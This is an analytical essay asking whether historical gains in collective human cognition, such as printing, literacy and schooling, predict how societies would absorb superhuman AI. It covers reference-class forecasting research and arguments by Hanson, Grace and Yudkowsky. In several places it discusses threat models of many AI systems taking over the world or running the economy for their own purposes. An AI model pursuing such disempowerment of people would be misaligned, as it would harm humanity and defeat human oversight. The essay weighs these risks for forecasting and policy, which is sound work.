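# Are past gains in collective human cognition a fair reference class for superhuman AI?

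## The argument that society has absorbed rising intelligence before

Collective cognition is a society's total ability to solve problems, which depends on its people, their skills, their tools and their organisation. It has risen through most of human history, and steeply in the last few centuries, as populations grew, most people learned to read, governments built schools, and average IQ scores climbed in many countries. The leading AI companies now hope to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts across most intellectual work. Some writers argue that because societies absorbed the earlier gains, they will probably absorb superhuman AI as well.

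The economist Robin Hanson stated the idea most clearly in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a short reply to the philosopher David Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers's *The singularity* (2010), published in the same journal, examined what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people and each generation of machines then built a more intelligent one. Chalmers argued that, unless a disaster or a concerted effort prevented it, this process would within centuries produce machines as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Such machines might compete with people for things of value and act on values that people would find disastrous.

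Hanson accepted the forecast but complained that anyone who extended existing trends would already have reached it, and that every generation faces dangers of that sort.

He started from the ordinary use of the word "intelligent", which people apply to machines, animals, teams, cities and nations that do well across a wide range of mental tasks. By that standard civilisation has become enormously more intelligent. On many mental tasks, Hanson wrote, the gap between people today and the people of a hundred thousand years ago is already as wide as the gap between those people and a mouse. He thought civilisation's total capacity was the right thing to measure, because the benefits Chalmers hoped for, such as cures for all diseases and an end to poverty, depend on what a whole society can do. Even tests that exclude outside help show a rise. The Flynn effect is the increase in average IQ scores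 across the twentieth century, about three points a decade in many countries. (At that rate, Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*, three centuries would add only ninety points.)

Hanson also expected growth to speed up. The forager population took roughly a million years to grow from ten thousand to ten million, doubling about every hundred thousand years. The farming population doubled roughly every thousand years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen. Each of these growth modes (long periods in which population or the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate) was some 70 to 100 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to two or three months. No society has lived through growth that fast, so the same extrapolation that makes superintelligence look like a continuation of past growth also predicts conditions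 well outside the historical record.

The other half of Hanson's reply concerns conflict. He loosely counts as our descendants anything that comes from us and resembles us in form, whether biological or mechanical. He then divides Chalmers's fears into two long-standing conflicts between generations. In the first, overlapping generations compete for resources, and the younger one usually becomes more capable. In the second, older generations want younger ones to keep their religion, customs and loyalties, and the young often do not. Societies have ways of managing both. For example, people save in midlife and draw on those savings in old age. In rich countries strangers mostly honor the savings, though crime, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce them.

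So Hanson's remedy for superintelligence is to strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts. The old would hold claims on the new economy, and could pay the young to preserve particular loyalties. The young would hesitate to break such contracts because they would depend on contract law themselves, and one large breach might undermine the rest. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a blog post about the article, he repeated his 2010 advice that people should keep the peace with machines through the same institutions they use among themselves.

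### Individual intellect and shared knowledge

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives a separate reason to measure intelligence at the level of society rather than the individual. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she challenges the familiar argument that humans dominate other animals because humans are cleverer, so anything cleverer than a human will dominate humans.

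She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average ability in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics brought to him from across the oceans. Much of Bob's advantage came from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence was his own. He inherits what other people worked out and saved up, and he lives among far more people, who have far better ways to coordinate. Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messaging. Within one society, however, intellect makes surprisingly little difference to how people live, and geniuses today live much as their neighbours do.

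Grace's second example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, who was renowned for his intelligence, joined the project, but he did not drastically shorten the work. Grace reckons that anyone who expects a single machine somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project is overestimating the machine by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Such a machine would more likely sell its work, as people do, and add to the common stock of knowledge instead of building a rival one.

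This is a good argument against fearing one clever machine but, as Grace recognises, a much weaker one against fearing a large number of them. She says that what matters is the total amount of cognitive labour, meaning thinking done by people or machines to accomplish something. AI systems that together slightly exceeded von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems that together matched a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI would be better than people at drawing on humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating. If power comes from belonging to a large, well-connected community of minds, machines might form such a community too.

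Her example also shows a gap in the term "superhuman AI", which compares a machine with individual people. Grace uses it for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and the definition given above requires a system to exceed the best human experts. An AI could do that in every field and still add little to collective cognition if only one copy were running. How much it adds depends on how many copies run, how fast they think and what people let them do.

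### The argument in premises

Neither Hanson nor Grace wrote the argument out in steps. Put together, Hanson's history and Grace's account of human power give something like this:

1. Collective cognition has risen greatly.
2. Societies absorbed the rise smoothly.
3. Superhuman AI would be another rise of the same kind.
4. So societies will probably absorb superhuman AI smoothly.

Smooth absorption here means that a society takes in a new capability without mass violence, collapse of its institutions or loss of control by the people already there. The argument relies on a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar to a new one, whose outcomes forecasters use to predict it. For example, an insurer prices a new driver's policy from the accident record of drivers of the same age. In this argument, the past cases are the spread of literacy, mass schooling, population growth and rising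 test scores, and the new case is superhuman AI.

Hardly anyone disputes that collective cognition has risen. It is much less clear that societies absorbed the rise smoothly, and Hanson does not quite claim that they did. In his 2012 reply, he notes that in the extreme a new generation might exterminate an old one. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he writes that for at least a century most change has been lawful and peaceful, and has not come about through theft or war. The Second World War is a large exception within that period. He also grants that coalitions have violently seized other people's property in the past and might do so again, with or without AI, and that humanity may have been lucky in the changes it has had so far.

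Whether society has absorbed a change also depends on who must still be in control afterward. Each generation ordinarily loses control to its children as it retires and dies. Hanson is comfortable with this, so his standard of success is looser than smooth absorption. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson predicted that change would not outrun our ability to adapt. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson answered that it was whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. By that definition, an economy that machines ran for their own purposes could count as having adapted well, which is not what most people mean when they ask whether society can absorb superhuman AI.

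The argument depends most on the claim that superhuman AI would be a rise of the same kind, which Hanson has defended repeatedly. In a comment on a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which a reader later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, he argued that it matters little whether our descendants are machines or meat. He attributed the trouble to faster change, which produces larger differences in capacity and values within a single lifetime. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also for Quillette, he called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". One commenter on the reposted text replied that a nuclear weapon or a computer virus could also be called a descendant, but nobody would then treat it as a child. The objection is fair, because calling AIs descendants does not show that they resemble children in the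 respects that kept earlier conflicts manageable.

In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson argues that conflicts between generations stayed manageable mainly because neighbouring generations had roughly comparable power, and that shared values mattered much less. If the next three hundred years bring as much change as the last hundred thousand, but through many short generations, each only a little more capable than the one before, he says the same events would happen faster and the old methods of managing conflict should still work. He concedes that these methods look insufficient if one machine with unpredictable values suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Chalmers thinks the gap in power between people and advanced AI would be enormous in any case.

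*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) is his most recent version of the argument. It reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone, partly because training a mind reveals little about what it will want later. Hanson replies that natural selection and culture also shape human descendants in ways nobody can foresee, so reasoning that condemns AI would condemn all changed descendants too. But a reader could accept the parallel and start to worry about both. The reply supports the claim that AI is no worse than other routes to a strange future, but it doesn't show that the future will be safe for the people now alive.

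### No catastrophe, or no preparation

People draw a weak conclusion from the historical argument, that catastrophe is not the default outcome, and a strong one, that superhuman AI needs no special preparation. The weak conclusion does not imply the strong one. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at five per cent would accept the weak conclusion and still have good reason to prepare, much as households insure against fires they do not expect.

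Hanson holds the weak conclusion. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he expects many competing organisations to supply many AIs, with law and customers pushing them towards civil behaviour, and he describes firms and governments as already "superintelligent" compared with any individual. His position on preparation has varied. In 2019 he came close to the strong conclusion, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was probably the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field to study nuclear war. But he also said that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, and his advice to wait depended on his view at the time that human-level AI was at least a century away.

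In 2023 Hanson still opposed a moratorium on AI research, but he proposed some preparations. He would plausibly extend liability law to failures that hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, and perhaps require those organisations to carry insurance. He also suggested that people buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", a policy that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He thought such a sudden change likely enough to consider, and said that most humans might starve in it without sufficient charity. He seems to think that familiar kinds of legal and financial institution will be enough, provided that people extend them in time.

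After listing the gaps in the case for catastrophe, Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Denying that doom is almost certain is a weaker claim than saying that things will go well by default, and it gives no support to doing nothing.

Others reject both conclusions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. It predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. A person can also take history seriously without siding with Hanson. The economist Roger Myerson compares AI with past technologies in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential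 Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ends by urging deliberate caution, above all in the countries that adopt AI first.

### Four questions for the historical cases

Historical evidence can at least partly settle whether past societies absorbed their gains smoothly, and the answer may be quite different from one gain to the next. Asking four questions about each gain makes the cases comparable.

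- How fast did the gain come? A count of years is not enough. As Hanson points out in *When Is “Soon”?*, what matters is whether one process is quick compared with another that has to keep up with it.
- Who held it? Hanson's argument leans on rough equality of power between neighbouring generations, and a skill that millions of people pick up disturbs that equality less than the same skill in a few hands. For AI he himself expects wealth to shift towards the AIs and the owners of AIs, hardware, energy and land, a group that leaves out almost everyone alive today.
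- What did it disrupt? A society can gain overall while some occupations, churches or governments lose badly, and a rising average will not show this.
- How long did adjustment take? A disturbance that settled down after a hundred and fifty years looks like a success to historians. Several generations lived and died inside it.

Past gains can count against the argument in two ways. A gain may have brought violence or the collapse of institutions, in which case societies did not absorb it smoothly. Or societies may have absorbed it well for a reason that would not apply to AI, such as having decades to adjust.

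Hanson allowed for the second possibility. Near the end of the 2012 reply, he lists some differences that might make conflict with future minds interestingly unlike past conflicts. Faster growth or longer lives could put more generations on Earth at once and widen the gap in ability between the oldest and the newest. He was more open about what this might mean in a 2023 blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. There he hopes that older minds could retire peacefully on their investments, but says that such hopes are "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

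He expected the other differences on his list to help. People could copy minds directly instead of raising each one from infancy, which might keep the new generation's values closer to the old one's. If designers could write values into a mind explicitly, where others could read them, teaching loyalty might become easier and more reliable than it has ever been with children. Both hopes depend on which mind gets copied and who writes the values. A faithful copy preserves the original's values, so it would mainly reassure people who share them.

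## How forecasters choose a reference class, and how well it works

The argument from literacy and schooling to superhuman AI is a forecast from a reference class. In this method, which psychologists call the outside view, the forecaster sets aside the details of the case and looks up how similar cases turned out. The alternative, the inside view, is to forecast from a causal account of the case itself, such as a plan that lists each step and how long it should take.

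The outside view became well regarded because it worked for tasks that people plan too optimistically. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before it was due but finished only one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before the deadline, so a forecaster who ignored their plans and asked only about earlier essays would have been right.

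A student's earlier essays are an obvious reference class for their next one. But most events belong to many classes with different track records, so the forecast depends on which class the forecaster picks.

### One guest, three probabilities

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a well-known puzzle about legal evidence. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the guests were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only guest who was both Canadian and a former scout. How likely is it that Alfred got in without paying?

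| Alfred's class | Members | Non-payers | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guests | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Each figure is a correct frequency, and Alfred belongs to all three classes. This is the reference class problem: one event gets different probabilities under different classifications, and the frequencies alone do not settle which to use. (Strictly, the published numbers give Alfred away. If Alfred had not paid, the nine paying scouts and the two paying Canadians would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid. If twenty had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

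The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the usual rule: use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer pricing a policy for a sixty-year-old smoker should use the death rate of sixty-year-old smokers, if it has enough of them on its books, rather than the rate for everyone aged sixty. But Roth and Tolbert point out that a class of people identical to the customer in every way would be empty. The insurer has to include people who differ from the customer in some way, and each choice of which differences to allow gives its own death rate.

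The rule gives no answer for Alfred. Neither class, scouts or Canadians, is a subset of the other, and the narrower class of Canadian scouts contains only Alfred. Many philosophers have followed Reichenbach in holding that no inference is possible in such a case. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019) argues instead that people can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion without any data on the overlap between the classes.

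Courts face the same problem when they value property or weigh statistical evidence against an accused drug smuggler, because each side can look for the reference class that suits it. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on legal evidence, recommends using the statistical theory of model selection, which compares models by how well they fit the data without needless complexity. This advice is sensible for house prices because thousands of sales are on record.

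The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every theory of probability informative enough to guide a decision faces some version of the reference class problem, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. The classical theory counts equally possible outcomes, so somebody has to decide how to divide the outcomes up. On the logical theory, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence included. Propensity theories treat probability as a tendency of a physical set-up, which somebody has to describe. Some purely subjective theories, which Hájek calls "no-theory" theories, escape the problem because they allow any consistent set of beliefs, but for that reason they give no guidance on what to believe about Alfred.

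Hájek thinks one part of the problem can be dissolved. If every probability is relative to a condition, then "0.10, given that Alfred was a scout" and "0.33, given that Alfred is Canadian" are both complete and do not conflict. The practical part remains, because a person deciding whether to accuse Alfred must still choose a condition to act on. Governments face the same choice with AI. Societies might have a good record with rises in collective cognition and a bad one with the arrival of powerful newcomers, and superhuman AI could fit both descriptions.

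Roth and Tolbert show that statistics can do more for someone who makes many forecasts of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two models, A and B, for predicting which patients will need readmission. Both fit the records of every group that anyone has thought to check, yet they disagree about many individual patients. The hospital can then proceed as follows:

1. Collect the patients on whom the models differ by more than some margin.
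2. Split them into those for whom A gives the higher probability and those for whom B does, and keep the larger group.
3. Look up how many patients in that group actually came back. The two models' average predictions for the group differ by more than the margin, so at least one model must be wrong by more than half of it.
4. Correct that model and start again.

Each correction lowers a model's average squared error. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the models agree about nearly every patient. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if the models start out fairly accurate, about 34,000 data points would bring the two models' predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95 per cent of patients.

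The choice of class matters less as outcomes accumulate. But Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that their method cannot fix an individual forecast. The forecast about superhuman AI is an individual one, and we have no records of other civilisations that built it.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Forecasters can still learn from experience whether people who use reference classes do better in general. Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

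B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Some tournaments use an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question.

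The best-known evidence comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, which won against four other university teams, asked its volunteers 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some volunteers to a course in probabilistic reasoning of an hour at most. Among other things, the course taught them to look for reference classes ("comparison classes" in the course materials). Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 per cent.

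It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from reference classes. In the first year, another group instead took a course on scenarios, which taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. They improved by 11 per cent, slightly more than the group that learned about reference classes.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used in each explanation. Comparison classes were the only principle with a significant link to better scores. Forecasters who reported using post-mortems did worse, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. The link for comparison classes could also be misleading, for example if careful people both use them and read more news.

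In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues called the box-ticking evidence "far from decisive", since people often misreport how they reached a judgement. They instead looked at what forecasters had written. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster took an inside view, writing about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which could be the start of a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within a class.

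Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognise the second style, using pairs of explanations from a hundred questions. They then applied it to a 2019 tournament whose forecasters were workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Among 485 forecasters, who had answered about 57 questions each, the use of comparison classes had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, a weak relationship that accounts for about three per cent of the differences in accuracy between them. Forecasters who wrote longer explanations also tended to be more accurate, and longer explanations were much more likely to contain a comparison class, but length alone had a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy.

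In the older Good Judgment data the correlation was stronger, at 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). In the fourth year's data, the researchers' program's ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.33 and the boxes forecasters ticked themselves at only 0.15, so the earlier study may have understated the link.

Besides using reference classes, good forecasters acknowledged arguments on both sides and tried to reconcile them. In the 2019 data, this predicted accuracy at least as well as using reference classes did, with a correlation of 0.20. The best forecasters seem to combine a base rate with an argument about the specific case.

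All these questions had clear answers that arrived soon. The tournaments' questions stayed open for between a few weeks and a little over a year, and those in the 2019 tournament for 97 days on average. The results support using reference classes for missile tests and elections much more strongly than for a change that has never happened before and might unfold over decades.

### Weighting cases by similarity

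A historical argument about AI is more like a business analogy than a forecasting tournament question, because the past cases are few and quite different from one another. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested how executives should use such cases.

Lovallo and colleagues first studied private-equity investment decisions. In McKinsey's account, a group at a private-equity company began by forecasting an ongoing investment from the bottom up, tracing its main steps and milestones from beginning to end. The researchers found that a reference class of many analogies worked better than a few analogies the decision maker knew well. Familiar analogies are probably a biased sample, since people tend to remember deals that were striking or that they worked on themselves.

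For their other test they forecast film revenues with a new method, similarity-based forecasting. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo explains that the forecasts needed only a poster, a description of one or two lines, and ratings of how similar the new film was to each of 40 others. A similarity-weighted average then gives the forecast:

F = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i and sᵢ is its rated similarity to the new case. Suppose three earlier films made $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, with similarity ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The forecast is (80 + 20 + 2) / 1.5, or $68 million, compared with a plain average of $50 million. Lovallo and colleagues found that their method beat regression models, which predict revenue from a fitted equation.

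The method suits the question about AI because it lets a forecaster include imperfect comparisons without treating them as equally good. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster can code smooth absorption as 1 and failure as 0, so the average is a probability. But two properties of the formula matter a great deal when the new case is unusual.

A forecast that averages past outcomes, weighted by similarity, always lies between the lowest and highest of those outcomes. If every past case went smoothly, the forecast chance of a smooth outcome is 100 per cent whatever the weights, so the choice of cases alone determines the forecast. The method also counts only relative similarity. Dividing every similarity rating by a hundred leaves the forecast unchanged, so a new film that barely resembles any of its 40 predecessors can get the same forecast as one that closely resembles them all. A forecaster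 has to judge separately whether the cases as a whole are similar enough to use.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried something similar on conflicts, which are closer to AI than films are. Experts listed past conflicts that resembled a new one, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then turned their answers into a forecast. Across eight conflicts, unaided expert judgement was right 32 per cent of the time, and forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so their higher accuracy may not be due to the procedure alone. Working together did not make experts' forecasts more accurate.

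*Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the operations research society INFORMS about a companion study, reports that unaided experts were right in 28 per cent of their high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of their low-confidence ones. Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time, according to Innovations Report, which carried the same release. Green had also found that role-playing a conflict cut forecasting errors by 47 per cent. Collecting analogies, which raised accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent, cut errors by only about a fifth. If the figures are comparable, acting out how the parties would respond to each other, which is closer to an inside view, helped more than collecting analogies did.

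Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to climate change, with less success. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Green and Armstrong had gathered analogies from the literature and from experts with different viewpoints, but they had described their target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". That wording led people to search for past alarms rather than past pollutants, which would have produced a different record.

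### Reference class tennis

The dispute over using the outside view for long-range forecasts is mainly about whether its success on ordinary tasks carries over to changes without close precedents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book on AI Hanson reviewed in 2025, addressed this question in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic, Phaecrinon.

Plato reasons that sleep and waking are opposites and each comes from the other. He concludes that life and death, which are also opposites, work the same way, so the living must come from the dead and souls must survive. Phaecrinon objects that dying is a different process from falling asleep. Plato replies that pointing out differences is just taking the inside view, and that research has shown the inside view to be inferior.

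Phaecrinon answers that the research dealt with tasks that hardly change from one time to the next. A person who always finishes Christmas shopping one day early can expect to do so again, but should not expect to finish writing a textbook one day early. Life also resembles a candle, which does not relight after it burns down. Phaecrinon says that when people cannot agree which resemblance matters, the outside view may not give a good estimate. Engineers use the inside view with great success, and they landed on the Moon when there were no earlier landings to base an estimate on.

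Plato has some good replies. If anyone may plead that their case is special, every manager of a late software project will do so. Engineers have earned trust through a long record of accurate calculations, and nobody has such a record for poorly understood processes. Two people who argue about causes may agree more easily, but they may both be wrong. Phaecrinon grants much of this, and would draw even a tentative conclusion from an inside view only when the support for it was extremely lopsided.

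In 2010 Yudkowsky named the problem "reference class tennis", after people on the forum LessWrong had proposed very different classes for AI. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. One contributor put the expectation of an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had come true by that contributor's count. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and so expected much faster economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and expect a complete break with the past.

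The outside view would have worked in some past cases. One defender pointed out that people expected growth to stop when coal seemed to be running low in the 1890s, and again during the food scares of the 1960s. Anyone who had looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly forecast continued growth. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the Moon landing, which people usually thought would never happen because nothing like them had happened before. Both lists may be cherry-picked. A better test would collect forecasts that people made before major changes, including forgotten ones, sort them by method and score them all. It would be hard to do fairly, because each side could use hindsight to claim the successful forecasts as its own.

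Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) objects to the term itself. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas because they sound weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes. The other methods gained credibility from experiments that had not tested them. He asked people to name the method they were using, and to call a comparison an analogy if it had few cases or weak similarities. He thinks analogies have some value but deserve less trust because they have to meet a lower standard.

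One reviewer of the post thought that giving up the phrase was far too absolute, because it had often improved the reviewer's own judgements. Another still used the phrase but agreed that it made Hanson's extrapolation from farming and industry sound stronger than it was.

Yudkowsky suggested in a comment on the same post that if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He argued that the experiments all involved drawing another sample from the same bag. For example, a student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as they are to each other, so the record contains most of what a forecaster needs.

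Other commenters doubted that the line is so sharp. One noted that even the late shopper has to decide whether to count the last ten years or every year since childhood. Another pointed out that any tournament question also has many possible reference classes, with no clear principle for choosing among them. Forecasters could have been consistently terrible at choosing, but they coped, and the commenter took this as at least a little evidence that the problem is manageable elsewhere. The same commenter granted that the freedom to choose might be far greater on other questions.

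This reply has some weight, because it shows that disagreement about classes doesn't by itself make them useless. But tournament forecasters answer dozens of questions and get a score for each, so people who choose classes badly can find out, and organisers can pick out those who choose well. Nobody has a comparable set of scores for forecasts of how civilisations absorb new kinds of mind. The closest record is of forecasts about AI itself, which mostly concern when AI would reach some ability, not what society would do next.

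### Four tests for a reference class

Yudkowsky's rule and the experimental evidence suggest four things to check before trusting a reference class.

A reference class needs enough cases. If each past rise in collective cognition had an even chance of going badly, four in a row would still go well one time in sixteen. A record of forty cases that all went well would be far more reassuring, because a true failure rate much above seven per cent would be unlikely to produce it. The forecaster also has to choose the cases without regard to how they ended, because it is easy to find five that ended well.

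The cases should also be independent. Literacy, schooling, population growth and rising test scores are not fully independent, because schools taught people to read and many of the same countries went through all four changes within a few centuries. If one favourable condition, such as a growing economy, kept all four changes peaceful, they are closer to one case than to four. Hanson's three growth modes raise a similar worry, because they give only two transitions, and the second happened under conditions the first had created.

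A shared causal mechanism matters because it gives a reason to expect the same result again. Two textbook projects run late for similar reasons, but a textbook project and a shopping trip share little besides a deadline. For AI, a forecaster therefore has to ask why societies absorbed earlier gains, if they did. Hanson argues that neighbouring generations had roughly comparable power and depended on the same laws. If he is right, the comparison depends on whether people and AI systems will be in the same position, which more examples of peaceful change between human generations would not settle. Checking for a shared mechanism requires a causal account of both the old cases and the new one, so even a forecaster committed to the outside view needs some inside view to choose a class.

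Finally, the new case should fall within the range of the old ones. An insurer can use records of drivers aged eighteen to eighty to price a policy for a driver of forty-five, even if it has never insured one of exactly that age, but not for a child of eight. The growth rate that Hanson extrapolates would be well beyond anything in the record. A case can be within the range on one feature and far outside it on another, so the forecaster has to check each feature that could affect the outcome.

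A set of cases that fails some of these tests can still be useful as an analogy. It may reveal a danger nobody had considered, or show that some kind of adjustment is possible. But it can't supply a probability that should be trusted over a good argument about causes. The same is true of the comparisons that pessimists prefer. The origin of life and the arrival of human design make a class of only two cases, billions of years apart, and Yudkowsky offered them mainly to show how easy it is to come up with reference classes. He would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

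## Printing and the spread of literacy in Europe

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. According to the historian Houston's *Literacy* (2011), very few Europeans could read and write in 1500, but by 1800 most adults in the north-west of the continent could. Of the historical gains in the argument about AI, the spread of literacy has the longest aftermath to examine.

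### How fast books and readers multiplied

The most widely used estimates of book output come from Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009). For printed books, they multiplied the number of editions in library catalogues by the likely size of a print run. The children's encyclopedia Vikidia reproduces their totals in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, and the growth rates below are calculated from those totals.

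| Period | Printed books | Average per year | Yearly growth since the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 12.6 million | 0.25 million | – |
| 16th century | 217 million | 2.2 million | 2.9% |
| 17th century | 532 million | 5.3 million | 0.9% |
| 18th century | 984 million | 9.8 million | 0.6% |

Each rate runs from the middle of one period to the middle of the next. Between 1475 and 1550, for instance, average output rose from 0.25 million to 2.17 million books a year:

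(2.17 / 0.25)^(1/75) − 1 ≈ 0.029

At that rate, output doubled about every 24 years, but by the eighteenth century a doubling took more than a hundred. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* estimates doubling times of 104 years before the press and 43 years after it, but it fits a single growth rate to each period, so the second figure averages over the slowdown. The early increase was still large. According to Our World in Data, western Europe produced some three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it produced in the fourteenth century.

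These totals are rough. Buringh and Van Zanden made no allowance for books that have vanished entirely, and they left out anything under fifty pages, which excludes most of the pamphlets that spread the Reformation. They also assumed that a typical print run grew from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800, so part of the growth in their totals comes from that assumption. Houston estimates 150 to 200 million copies for the sixteenth century and 1,500 million for the eighteenth, which implies growth of 1.0 to 1.2 per cent a year between the two centuries, compared with 0.8 per cent in Buringh and Van Zanden's figures.

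Literacy is harder to estimate, because nobody surveyed it across Europe before 1800. Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* explains how Buringh and Van Zanden inferred it from the number of books per person. They adjusted for falling prices by assuming that a one per cent fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4 per cent. Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, so the fall alone would multiply purchases by 3^1.4, or about 4.7. Only growth beyond that would suggest new readers. The method is reasonable, but its results can't independently confirm that printing made people literate, because they are inferred from the number of books.

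Historians more often measure literacy by counting the people who could sign a marriage register or a court document. According to a Macmillan history textbook, only one man in six in France and Scotland was even barely literate in 1600, and one in four in England. By 1800 almost nine in ten Scottish men were literate, as were two in three French men and a little over half of English men. Those figures imply that the literate share of men grew by about 0.8 per cent a year in Scotland, 0.7 in France and 0.4 in England. Most of the rise came in the eighteenth century.

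Local change could be much quicker. On some estates in Jutland, in northern Denmark, the share of men who could not sign their names fell from four-fifths around 1720 to a tenth by 1800. On an estate in southern Denmark, illiteracy stayed near 90 per cent throughout the century. Literacy also fell at times, as in parts of Poland during political and military upheaval, and in some early industrial towns where children worked instead of going to school. Most of western Europe reached mass literacy before compulsory state schooling. In Portugal, most people could not read and write until the 1940s.

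Signatures may understate how many people could read, because schools taught reading first and many children left before they learned to write. In Sweden, where most people learned to read at home, a third of adults passed the church's reading tests in the mid-seventeenth century and more than four in five did a century later. But the tests used set religious texts, which people could partly memorise. One authority whom Houston cites estimated that 10 per cent of people in the German lands could read critically as late as 1750. Someone still had to teach each reader, even though a press could print a thousand copies of a text in a few weeks.

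### Who gained first

Presses spread quickly, and by 1500 printers had set them up in 205 European cities, about one in nine of the cities on record. The trade was new, so guild rules did not cover it, and governments and the Church mostly left it alone. But few people could enter it. Equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and the alloy for the type was a trade secret, so nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle.

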